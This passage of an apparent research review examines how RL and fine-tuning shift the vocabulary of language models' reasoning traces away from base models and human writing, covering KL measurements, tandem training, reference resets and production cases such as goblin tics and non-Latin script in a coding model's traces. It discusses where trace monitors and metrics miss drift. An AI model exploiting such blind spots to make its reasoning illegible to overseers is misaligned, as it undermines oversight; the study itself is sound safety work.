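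Another experiment gives less support to the idea that the changed positions matter most. When Meng and colleagues strengthened the training signal at positions that were already changing, a smaller model's average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Strengthening it at positions that had changed little raised accuracy almost as much, to 44.9%.

Most of the swapped tokens were plausible, and a person would often regard the two choices as interchangeable. Where the models diverged strongly, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The changes also depended on context. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions, but the probabilities had hardly changed in the great majority of places where it occurred. Counting words would reveal little about these changes, and a reader would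 have no reason to find the text strange.

At about 5% of the strongly changed positions, the DAPO model's most likely token had a probability below 1% in the base model, which leaves more room for odd vocabulary. These positions make up under 1% of the total, but a trace of 3,600 tokens could still contain about 30 of them. Meng and colleagues suggest that promoting such unlikely tokens may matter for reasoning, but they did not test whether it makes the text harder to follow.

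Near-zero divergence at each position can also hide small shifts that add up over a whole trace. The main analysis kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, so a word used once in 10,000 times would usually be excluded. The full distributions showed much the same pattern, but even with them, tripling that word's frequency would barely change the divergence. If 3,000 positions each shifted by 0.0005 nats, they would add 1.5 nats to the whole-trace divergence but appear in a histogram as a spike at zero.

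Meng and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 200 steps of DAPO training. They measured each checkpoint's divergence from the base model on the same text, the final model's traces. Divergence rose throughout training, and it rose fastest at the positions that had already changed most. In another model, trained for nearly twice as many steps, divergence was still close to zero at most positions.

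### Fine-tuning usually moves a model further

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. For supervised fine-tuning, they used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and based the reward only on the answer. They then compared each model's token distributions with the base model's on MATH-500 and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "include a title".

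| | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on MATH-500 | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL divergence on IFEval | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average change in a token's rank | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 77.2% | 87.8% |

The fine-tuned model in the table learned from solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote without its long "thinking" mode. The divergences appear to be per-token averages. If so, even the smallest, 0.019, adds up to 19 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is still considerable drift.

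One example shows how a style learned in training can spread to other tasks. When asked to write a resignation email, a model fine-tuned on thinking-mode solutions ranked 158 tokens differently from the base model, including many uses of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The model trained by reinforcement learning ranked 14 differently, including "formally" and the angle brackets that the prompt asked for. The counts partly reflect length, since a model that writes out its reasoning before the email produces more tokens whose rank can change.

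Meng and colleagues found the same contrast in Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning produced larger changes at more positions, spread over the whole trace. But in both studies the fine-tuning examples came from another model, so that model's style may account for much of the measured distance.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated the training method from the source of the text by comparing four methods on a set of chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler method, 1–0 Reinforce, trained the model on its own attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning and SimPO trained it on text written elsewhere. Only GRPO and SimPO also used wrong answers as examples of what to avoid.

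The methods that used the model's own attempts reached the same accuracy with much less divergence, whether or not they also used wrong answers. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, repeated as the model changes. Learning from its own text therefore seems to be what keeps a model close to its starting point, and reinforcement learning has this effect because it samples from the model it is training.

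To explain catastrophic forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills than the others. A curve based only on KL(base ‖ π), the divergence between the base model and the trained model measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

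The fit was closer in a toy problem, where a small network labelled handwritten digits as even or odd and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. KL(base ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation and KL(π ‖ base) explained 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the base model, and a network fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the divergence matters more than the algorithm, though it concerns keeping old skills rather than a human way of writing.

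They also prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest KL(π ‖ base). One condition is that the set of models the network can represent is convex, meaning it contains every blend of its members. Real networks do not satisfy this in general. The theorem also takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction from their predictor of forgetting, KL(base ‖ π), which is infinite if π is perfectly accurate and the base model makes mistakes.

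### How small drift and unlimited drift can both hold

Sullivan and Koller's proof that drift has no limit relies on a single jump to a model that writes strange traces. Real training cannot make that jump because it can only reward traces the model samples. If the starting model assigns a 1% probability to each token of a strange 200-token trace, the whole trace has a probability of 10^−400, so the model will never sample it.

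Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the model already writes occasionally. Each update makes some of that text more common, which also makes slightly different text more likely to appear, and the reward does nothing to return the model to where it started. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples moves the model towards them, even if the base model was very unlikely to write them. This can quickly take the model far from the base model, but the updates get smaller as the model comes to match the examples.

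On this account, fine-tuning could move a model further from the base model early on, while reinforcement learning could move it further in a long enough run. The steady rise in divergence that Meng and colleagues saw over 200 steps is consistent with this but does not establish it. A proper test would continue both kinds of training for much longer and plot the divergence at every checkpoint.

Task difficulty also matters. Even a model that stays as close as possible to the base model can end up far from it on problems the base model almost never solves, because every good solution is far from what the base model would write. Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly on unfamiliar tasks, but most of the models in these experiments started with some ability at the task.

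The theorem and the experiments also use different reference points. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions could move a model far from its base and closer to human language. Choosing the method with the lower divergence from the base model would then favour the one that had done less to bring the text closer to human writing.

### Training with a frozen partner

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried to limit drift by having the model they were training write each solution jointly with a frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A fair coin toss at every word boundary decides which copy continues. The coin is also tossed if 32 tokens pass without a boundary, as can happen inside a long formula. A program checks the final answer, and the reward updates the trained copy only on the tokens it wrote.

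If the trained copy writes something that the frozen copy cannot continue, the pair is more likely to fail. Jiao and colleagues switched between the copies at the word level because a model could avoid sentence-level switches by not ending its sentences. They compared this tandem method with ordinary GRPO, using the same starting model and about 40,000 competition problems. The two trained models were about equally accurate when each worked alone.

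Pooled over the test problems, the tandem model's token frequencies had a 37% lower Jensen–Shannon divergence from the frozen copy's than the GRPO model's did. The difference appeared in both common and rare tokens. Of the tokens whose frequencies GRPO had shifted most, 91% were closer to their original frequency in the tandem model.

The tokens that the GRPO model overused most were headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, which are ordinary markup in a formatted report. The tandem model overused ordinary phrases that link one step to the next. The GRPO model used some linking phrases, such as "That is," and "This gives", less often than the frozen copy did, while the tandem model used them about as often as the frozen copy.

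Jiao and colleagues also measured how well the frozen copy could predict each trained model's traces. Its prediction loss (cross-entropy per token) was 0.129 nats on GRPO's traces and 0.118 on the tandem model's. The difference was largest on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, where the losses were 0.113 for GRPO and 0.093 for the tandem model. On AIME, the loss was 0.147 for both.

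The AIME results show that a model can be closer to a reader's distribution without its text being easier for that reader to predict. Jiao and colleagues also measured how much the token probabilities of the trained model and the frozen copy overlapped at each position. On AIME, the overlap was 95.4% for GRPO and 96.9% for the tandem model, but the frozen copy's loss was the same on both models' text.

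The explanation is that prediction loss has two parts:

frozen copy's loss = trained model's loss on its own text + average log-ratio

Averaged over the four benchmarks, GRPO's prediction loss of 0.129 under the frozen copy splits into 0.064 from the GRPO model's own loss on its text and 0.066 from the log-ratio between the two models. The tandem model's 0.118 splits into 0.088 and 0.030. By log-ratio, the GRPO model had moved more than twice as far from the frozen copy as the tandem model had, but it also found its own text easier to predict, which offset most of that difference in the total. A monitor that tracked only prediction loss could therefore show a steady value while the model drifted and its text became more repetitive. The log-ratios are not exact KL divergences, because Jiao and colleagues sampled the traces with settings that favour likely tokens.

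Their other runs show further differences between the measures. In the table, accuracy is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. In the shared test, the trained model and the frozen copy took turns writing whole reasoning steps.

| Run | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when sharing | Frozen copy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint (step 200) | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
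| GRPO, step 120 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with a weak KL penalty | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem, best checkpoint (step 120) | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

The best GRPO checkpoint was trained for 200 steps, and the best tandem checkpoint for 120. At step 120, the frozen copy predicted GRPO's traces slightly better than the tandem model's. Part of the tandem model's advantage in prediction loss therefore comes from stopping earlier, and the same may be true of the 37% gap in token frequencies. Stopping earlier does not explain the tandem model's advantage in shared work, because at step 120 it kept 99.8% of its solo accuracy while GRPO kept 95.2%.

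So the frozen copy was not best at continuing the reasoning from the runs that were easiest to predict. Predictability is also a weak indicator of understanding, because a trace that repeated one obvious sentence would be very easy for the frozen copy to predict, but a person would learn nothing from it.

Jiao and colleagues found a further difference that the averages did not show. They used another model to sort reasoning steps by whether they made sense on their own. The frozen copy predicted the openings of self-contained steps about equally well for both trained models. For steps that relied on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works", its loss was about 0.07 nats lower for the tandem model than for the GRPO model. The sorting was rough, since a simple rule based on first words agreed with the model on only 73.5% of steps, but the rule gave almost the same gap. If GRPO's traces are harder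 to follow, the reason may therefore be the links between steps, which single-word counts do not measure.

### Losing track of the starting point

A KL penalty is meant to keep a model near a fixed reference, but some training recipes replace the reference with a recent checkpoint. The 2025 paper *ProRL*, which Sullivan and Koller cite as evidence that long training can produce new behaviour, describes one such recipe. Replacing the reference lets training continue when the penalty has begun to hold the model back, but it also resets the reported divergence to zero.

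If the reference is reset after each training stage, the divergences measured at each stage can add up to much less than the total divergence from the start. For example, the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is d²/2 nats, where d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Suppose each of four training stages moves the curve one standard deviation in the same direction. The divergence measured at each stage is 0.5 nats, for a sum of 2 nats. But the final curve is four standard deviations from the start, so the total divergence is 8 nats, four times that sum.

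The values logged for each stage do not determine the total divergence from the base model. The same values would also be logged if each stage had moved the model in an unrelated direction, for a total of 2 nats, or if the second and fourth stages had undone the first and third, for a total of zero.

Resetting the reference also weakens the penalty. With a fixed reference, the fourth stage raises the divergence from 4.5 to 8 nats, so the model is penalized for an extra 3.5 nats. After a reset, it is penalized for only 0.5 nats, a seventh as much for the same step.

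Models trained without a KL penalty, both in DAPO and by Shenfeld and colleagues, still stayed fairly close to the base model, so removing the penalty does not by itself cause a large drift. Keeping the penalty does not guarantee less drift either. In Jiao and colleagues' runs, the weak penalty barely changed the frozen copy's loss, and the strong one lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

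GRPO and DAPO have another restraint, called clipping. In DAPO's usual settings, once a token's probability has risen by 28% relative to the model that wrote the current batch, the objective gives no further reward for raising it. But each new batch comes from the latest model, so the 28% is measured from a new starting point each time. A token whose probability rose by 28% per batch would be more than three times as likely after five batches and almost twelve times as likely after ten.

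A developer can measure every checkpoint against the original model even if the penalty uses a newer reference. To estimate KL(base ‖ π), the developer can sample traces from the original model once and score them with each checkpoint. This divergence gives little weight to phrases the original model rarely writes, so the developer also needs fresh traces from each checkpoint to estimate KL(π ‖ base).

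The choice of starting model can hide earlier drift, just as a reset can. Jiao et al. and Shenfeld et al. both started with "Instruct" models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. Both papers measure divergence from those models, so their figures leave out any effect the earlier training had on the models' language.

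## Studies that compare model text with human-written text

Researchers test whether training has made a model's text less like human writing by comparing it with human text. The choice of human text can change the result by a factor of hundreds.

### Choosing the human text

A model writes its reasoning trace before it answers, for no particular reader, and leaves its false starts in the text. No common kind of human writing has all three features.

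| Human text | How it resembles a trace | Supply | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published solutions | Same problems, symbols and technical words | Very large | Authors remove dead ends and hesitation |
| Forum answers | Informal working on a specific problem | Very large | Authors are explaining to someone else |
| Private notes | Written for the writer alone, dead ends included | Very small | Heavy abbreviation; few people share their notes |
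| Transcripts of people thinking aloud | Produced while the person solves the problem | Thousands of short recordings | Speech, not writing; obvious steps go unsaid |

Published solutions are the easiest human text to match to a model's problems, but they would make every "wait" and "hmm" in a reasoning trace look like drift, even though a person talking through the same problem might say both. Private notes are probably the closest match in purpose, but no study seems to have compared them with traces. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) used about 500,000 words from the question-and-answer forum StackExchange as its human baseline for conversations about code.

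### People thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind while they solve a problem. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, ran what they believe is the largest such experiment. They collected 4,947 usable recordings from 541 people playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

Speaking did not seem to change how people reasoned. The people who spoke took slightly longer than a silent group (125 seconds versus 118) and solved fewer of the problems (49% versus 53%), though the difference in problems solved could be due to chance. The same problems were hard for both groups.

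The transcripts need cleaning before any word count. Nearly a fifth of the original recordings contained nothing relevant to the game, and the transcription software tended to turn silence into stock phrases such as "Thank you". If left in, these phrases would look like a human habit of reasoning.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison between models' reasoning traces and the speech of people solving problems. The researchers collected 1,346 transcripts from people working on 30 problems that needed no expertise. Fifteen reasoning models each wrote one trace per problem, 450 in total. GPT-4.1 then marked where each text showed any of 28 "cognitive elements", such as verifying a step or backtracking.

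Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. People more often showed awareness of themselves and of their situation. For example, in response to a problem about a friend who is slow to answer texts, one participant talked about why quick replies mattered to them, while a small Olmo model treated the problem as someone else's.

Some of this gap comes from the difference between speech and writing, because speakers leave well-practised steps unsaid, as Li and colleagues note. The length adjustment, which divides by the logarithm of a trace's length, may also be too weak. In the example they print, the model's trace is 2.6 times as long as the person's, but the logarithm of its length is less than a fifth larger. If the number of elements grows faster than the logarithm of length, long traces will still look denser.

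The coherence result is more useful for oversight. On a scale from 0 to 2, the logical coherence of human transcripts averaged 1.81 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. For models, the difference was only 0.18. Models mostly don't sound confused when their reasoning fails, whereas people tend to. A grader that scores legibility would reward this departure from human reasoning.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) took 630 remarks by ten chemistry students and asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and supply the next remark. The model's remarks were much longer, stuck more closely to what came before, and had a slightly less varied vocabulary. Where one student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 produced a worked solution. The study is less informative about reasoning traces because it tests how well a model imitates a student, not how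 it reasons unprompted.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they worked out the rules of unfamiliar computer games. They compared 144 successful human games with 250 published records of models playing the same games. People described a rule only roughly, leaving out details such as its timing, in 50.0% of their games. Models did so in 14.3% of the 119 successful games in this comparison. One model, for example, recorded an enemy's route as a list of row coordinates. The software around the models may explain part of this difference, because one of the systems builds an executable model of the game, which needs exact numbers.

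None of these studies pools the words from models' reasoning traces and measures how far they diverge from human speech. They also compare finished models, so they can't show whether a gap arose during reinforcement learning or existed before it.

### When genre looks like drift

Two texts can differ because they have different kinds of writer or belong to different genres, and a pooled measure combines both differences. In *Represented but misread* (2026), current models told to imitate a private group chat used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students whose real messages served as the comparison. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), the models tested used more nouns and adjectives than people did in argumentative essays. A score for noun-heavy style would therefore place models below human writing in the group chat and above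 it in the essays.

Training can also move a model from one human genre to another. The headings and bold labels that Jiao and colleagues' GRPO model overused are normal in a business report. The model might therefore appear to move closer to human writing when compared with reports, though it would appear to drift away when compared with speech.

### Human writing has changed too

Human language is moving towards model text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. The rise is attributed to ChatGPT based on a comparison with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without it.

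*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech but is more cautious about the cause, because nobody can observe how people would have spoken without language models. The rise in writing was much sharper, probably more because people were using models to write than because their own vocabulary had changed. Estimates for scientific abstracts also suggest that people were using models to write.

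A recent reference corpus tends to make drift look smaller. Suppose a word occurs once per million words in old human text, 5 times in new human text, and 20 times in a model's traces. Replacing the old corpus with the new one cuts the model's apparent overuse from 20-fold to 4-fold, although the model hasn't changed.

The simplest way to avoid model influence in the human sample is to use text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays from 2021 for this reason. But an old corpus lacks words for recent events and software, so those words will look new even when a person writes them. Recent think-aloud recordings avoid model-written text, but they can still contain habits the speakers picked up from models.

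### Constructions that are hard to read

Clark and colleagues looked for constructions that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. They counted these features:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Word pairs absent from a reference corpus | "reader-patience budget" |
| Long distances between grammatically linked words | a subject far from its verb |
| Object relative clauses, with or without "that" | "the house the contractors built" |
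| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs for living things | "this asymmetry bites" |

The study also measured how predictable the text was to a simple model of three-word sequences. The main corpus came from nine models: four of Anthropic's Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the open-weight GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model held ten casual conversations with a simulated user, worked on bugs in five software projects, and wrote 70 school essays. Five smaller Llama and Olmo models did some of the same tasks.

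The human baselines were film and television subtitles for chat, StackExchange text for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring school essays for essay writing. All nine models used more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects than the human writers. Most also placed grammatically linked words farther apart, stacked more nouns together, and, in chat, used more relative clauses without "that".

Subtitles are a poor baseline for a chat about renting a flat because they are scripted dialogue. The human essays are a better match because they answer the same assignments as the models' essays, and they are the only human baseline for rare word pairs and lifeless subjects. But school students wrote them, and the models were not told to write like students. Educated adults might use rare word pairs more often than teenagers do.

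For their second comparison, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the content but changes the wording. This comparison doesn't need a matching human text. If a feature becomes rarer after the translation, the model had used it where another wording was available.

Rare word pairs became less common for almost all the leading models in all three settings. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects, and relative clauses without "that" mostly became less common too. Relative clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests the models tend to leave out optional words. The changes were smaller in the essays than in the longer exchanges.

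Translation software tends to use common phrasing, so some rare pairs would disappear from any text it translated. The small changes in the Llama models and the Olmo base model suggest that translation doesn't explain the whole loss. Putting the student essays through the same translation would help show how much it does explain.

Within the Olmo family, the effects grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model, whose effects were as large as those of the leading models. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, though the 95% intervals were clearly separate in only eight.

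These findings all concern text written for users. Clark and colleagues analysed only the final reply to each message and left out the reasoning traces. Developers may train replies for style but not traces, so findings about replies may not hold for traces.

### A length penalty

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards dense text, and they ran an experiment to show that pressure toward dense text can change grammar. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to turn descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had two correct wordings, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". One wording was shorter than the other, except in one type of sentence, used as a control, where both were equally long.

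The reward was 1 for a correct, well-formed sentence, minus a penalty λ for each token. Some runs also had a KL penalty of strength β for leaving the original model. If the shorter wording saves Δ tokens, the best possible policy satisfies

ln( π(short) / π(long) ) = ln( base(short) / base(long) ) + λΔ/β

With their strongest length penalty (λ = 0.1) and β = 0.04, saving one token adds 2.5 to the log-odds of the shorter wording. A model that began with an even split would then choose that wording about 92% of the time, compared with only 56% at λ = 0.01. Without a KL penalty, the formula has no solution, and the preference can keep growing as long as training continues.

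Without a KL penalty, every run with a length penalty ended up almost always choosing the shorter wording, whereas people choose between the wordings according to context. The preference for shorter wording also appeared in other phrases with an optional "that", such as "so that", but in little else. Of four unrelated pairs of constructions, only one shifted, and only without the KL penalty.

The runs with neither penalty are the most relevant to language drift. Their reward favoured neither wording, yet the share of short sentences ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. This is the same kind of unopposed drift as in the "pivot" example, but it happened in actual training. The missing "that" would be obvious in a count over a few hundred sentences, but not in any single sentence.

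The experiment shows that a length penalty can have this effect, but it doesn't establish that one caused the style of Claude or GPT. Clark and colleagues point out that training on human feedback tends to reward longer answers.

### What revising an essay does to its vocabulary

A divergence is easier to interpret when compared with a familiar effect, such as that of people revising their own essays. Abdulhai and colleagues provide this comparison. In 2021, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Three models later revised the same first drafts using the same comments.

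Abdulhai and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of each essay's first draft and its revision. Most human revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When Claude Haiku was asked for a general improvement, its revisions averaged 0.476. Many of GPT-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

The divergence can't exceed 0.693 in nats, so scores above 0.7 must be either in bits or square roots of the divergence, which some software returns instead. Haiku's average divergence is about twice that of typical human text if the scores are in bits, and nearly four times if they are square roots.

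These scores shouldn't be compared with a divergence between two large sets of traces, because short texts differ a great deal by chance. Two independent 600-word essays with 400 distinct words between them would have a divergence of about 0.24 bits from sampling error alone, even if their writers had the same habits. Human revisers score low partly because they keep most of their sentences. A person who rewrote the draft from scratch might well score as high as Haiku, but the study has no such group. The score therefore measures how much of a text the reviser replaced, and only partly reflects how human the new words are.

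The direction of the changes separates people from models more clearly. Abdulhai and colleagues compared embeddings and found that human revisions moved the essays in many directions, while the models moved them all in roughly the same one. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%, while the models used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. Pooling the essays would separate people from models more sharply than scoring each essay alone, because scattered changes largely cancel and shared ones remain.

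### Whether later training is to blame

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that the recognisable style of AI text does not come from instruction tuning or human feedback. Mahapatra divides the frequency of each of 24 features in a model's text by its frequency in a human corpus. The features include headings, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". A ratio of 1 means the frequencies match. The table gives the average ratio for four base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

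| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

The average divergence rises with later training in three of the four pairs, almost 13-fold for OLMo, but none of the differences is significant. Mahapatra takes this as evidence that later training doesn't make the divergence worse. It is very weak evidence against smaller rises, because the test couldn't detect even the one for OLMo.

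The test is weak because one feature can dominate an average of ratios. OLMo's instruction-tuned version used headings about 2,097 times as often as the human corpus, and this ratio contributes 87 of the 104.60 average. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of corpus. Mahapatra compared OLMo with Dolma, the collection its developers trained it on, but compared most of the other models with an older collection called the Pile. By the study's counts, headings are about 800 times as common in the Pile as in Dolma, so the same OLMo text would use headings only 2.6 times as often as the Pile.

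Genre also affects every ratio in the study, because the prompts ask for essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change, while the Pile and Dolma contain many kinds of document. Human essays on those subjects would also use "however" and "in conclusion" more often than the average web page. Mahapatra accepts this and attributes the most extreme ratios mainly to the formal setting. The size of these ratios therefore can't show how much of the style is peculiar to models.

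Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion with a better-controlled comparison. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one, so the texts they compared were about the same in genre, subject and length.

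One study scores a text by finding, for each word, the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a very large corpus from before 2023, then averaging the lengths of these runs. A text whose word pairs never occur in the corpus scores about 1 at most, and familiar phrases raise the score. In all five genres, human text scored highest, base models came next, and post-trained models scored lowest. The human scores may be too high because some of the human texts may be in the corpus, but this doesn't explain the gap between base and post-trained models. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'.

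This is much stronger evidence than four non-significant tests, so later training probably moves models away from human writing. Anand and colleagues' comparison doesn't identify which stage is responsible, since post-training covers everything after the first training on raw text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites work that traces the overuse of words such as "delve" to human feedback. Clark and colleagues suspect training on checkable answers, but they are explaining different features, so both explanations could be right.

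One of Mahapatra's results is evidence against attributing the overuse of such phrases entirely to a model's own post-training. The Llama-3.1-8B base model has the highest ratio for "delve into", about 178. The prompts probably explain part of this ratio, and the phrase is so rare in the Pile that the sample contained only about 18 examples. Llama's pretraining data may also have included text written by earlier models. If so, a comparison with that base model would not reveal the overuse.

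### Following the change instead of the level

The distance between reasoning traces and a human corpus always includes some difference in genre. A better design keeps the human corpus, the problems and the sample sizes fixed, measures every checkpoint against that corpus, and tracks how the distance changes. Most of the genre difference is the same at every checkpoint, so it can't account for a steady rise in distance. Sampling bias also stays roughly constant.

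The genre difference does not cancel completely, though. Suppose the human corpus in the earlier example uses "pivot" as often as the base model does. When the model's rate triples, KL(model ‖ human corpus) rises by 0.00013 nats if there is no genre difference, as before, but by only 0.00003 if the genre difference is 0.5 nats. With a genre difference of 1 nat, the KL falls by 0.00007, so the model seems to have become slightly more human. This happens because each extra "pivot" replaces a word whose rate is, on average, further from its rate in the human corpus.

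A study should therefore track individual words and constructions as well as the total, preferably comparing them with two human corpora from different genres. The table shows two invented cases, in occurrences per million words.

| Word | Published solutions | Thinking aloud | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wait" | 5 | 2,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| "pivot" | 80 | 120 | 100 | 300 |

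The rise in "wait" makes the model's text less like published solutions but more like speech, so it could be a change of genre. "Pivot" is more frequent in the trained model's text than in either human corpus, which is better evidence of drift. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model may have moved towards a third kind of human writing that neither corpus covers.

Each training run also needs its own series of measurements. In Clark and colleagues' runs without penalties, some seeds ended up producing only short sentences and others only long ones. Averaging sentence length across such runs could show almost no change, even though it had changed a lot in individual models.

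## Word-frequency shifts reported in production models

Word counts from production models, which companies offer to the public, are much rarer than counts from laboratory experiments. Three of the clearest cases come from OpenAI: mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers, non-Latin script in a coding model's reasoning traces, and ordinary words such as "watchers" that o3 came to use in a new sense.

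### Goblins in ChatGPT's answers

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit did not show up in any evaluation score or training metric. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics after users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

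OpenAI counted these words only because someone had noticed them. A comparison of the whole vocabulary would have found them without anyone noticing them first. If occurrences are independent, a 175% rise in "goblin" passes the strict Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 words once the word occurs about 30 times in the old sample and 80 times in a new one of equal size. "Gremlin" would need about 230 and 350 occurrences, which is still tiny compared with how much text ChatGPT produces. It would have been harder to pick these two words out of a long list of others that had also changed, many for harmless reasons.

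The frequency of "goblin" didn't look alarming at the time. A few months later, it rose by more with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI broke the count down by the personality users had chosen for the model in ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

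With a gap that large, the pooled count depends on what users choose as well as on the model. If the share of Nerdy responses had doubled to 5% with no change to the model, mentions of "goblin" across ChatGPT would have risen by about two-thirds. Laboratory comparisons avoid this problem by giving every checkpoint the same prompts.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. This doesn't prove that the words themselves earned the higher scores, since they may have tended to appear in outputs that were playful in other ways too. Training would make the words more common in either case.

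The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs written without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the model's outputs become examples for later fine-tuning and strengthen the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Someone has to read the words in context to tell tics from legitimate uses, because both add equally to the count.

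OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never launched with the Nerdy option, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

The goblin case concerns answers, not reasoning traces. Because the Nerdy reward acted directly on style, the case is not evidence that traces drift when only the answer is rewarded. It does show that a verbal habit can spread well beyond the setting in which training rewarded it. OpenAI's method of finding the cause would also be less informative for traces. When only the answer is rewarded, comparing attempts with and without a word shows only whether the attempts with the word were right more often, which could be a coincidence.

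### Foreign scripts in a coding model's traces

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined reasoning traces from a near-final version of the model and found that 0.55% of the tokens were in non-Latin script. The figure was 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2 called Robin Alpha. At these rates, GPT-5.3-Codex would produce five or six such tokens in every 1,000 on average, and GPT-5 about one in every 6,000.

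This measure needs no reference corpus or preselected word list, because a program can recognise a script from its characters alone. It misses foreign words written in the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish ones, and would also count Greek letters in formulas unless Apollo excluded them.

Apollo observed that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones in otherwise English reasoning, so a reader who knew both languages could presumably follow them. More worryingly, the words were also more common where the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

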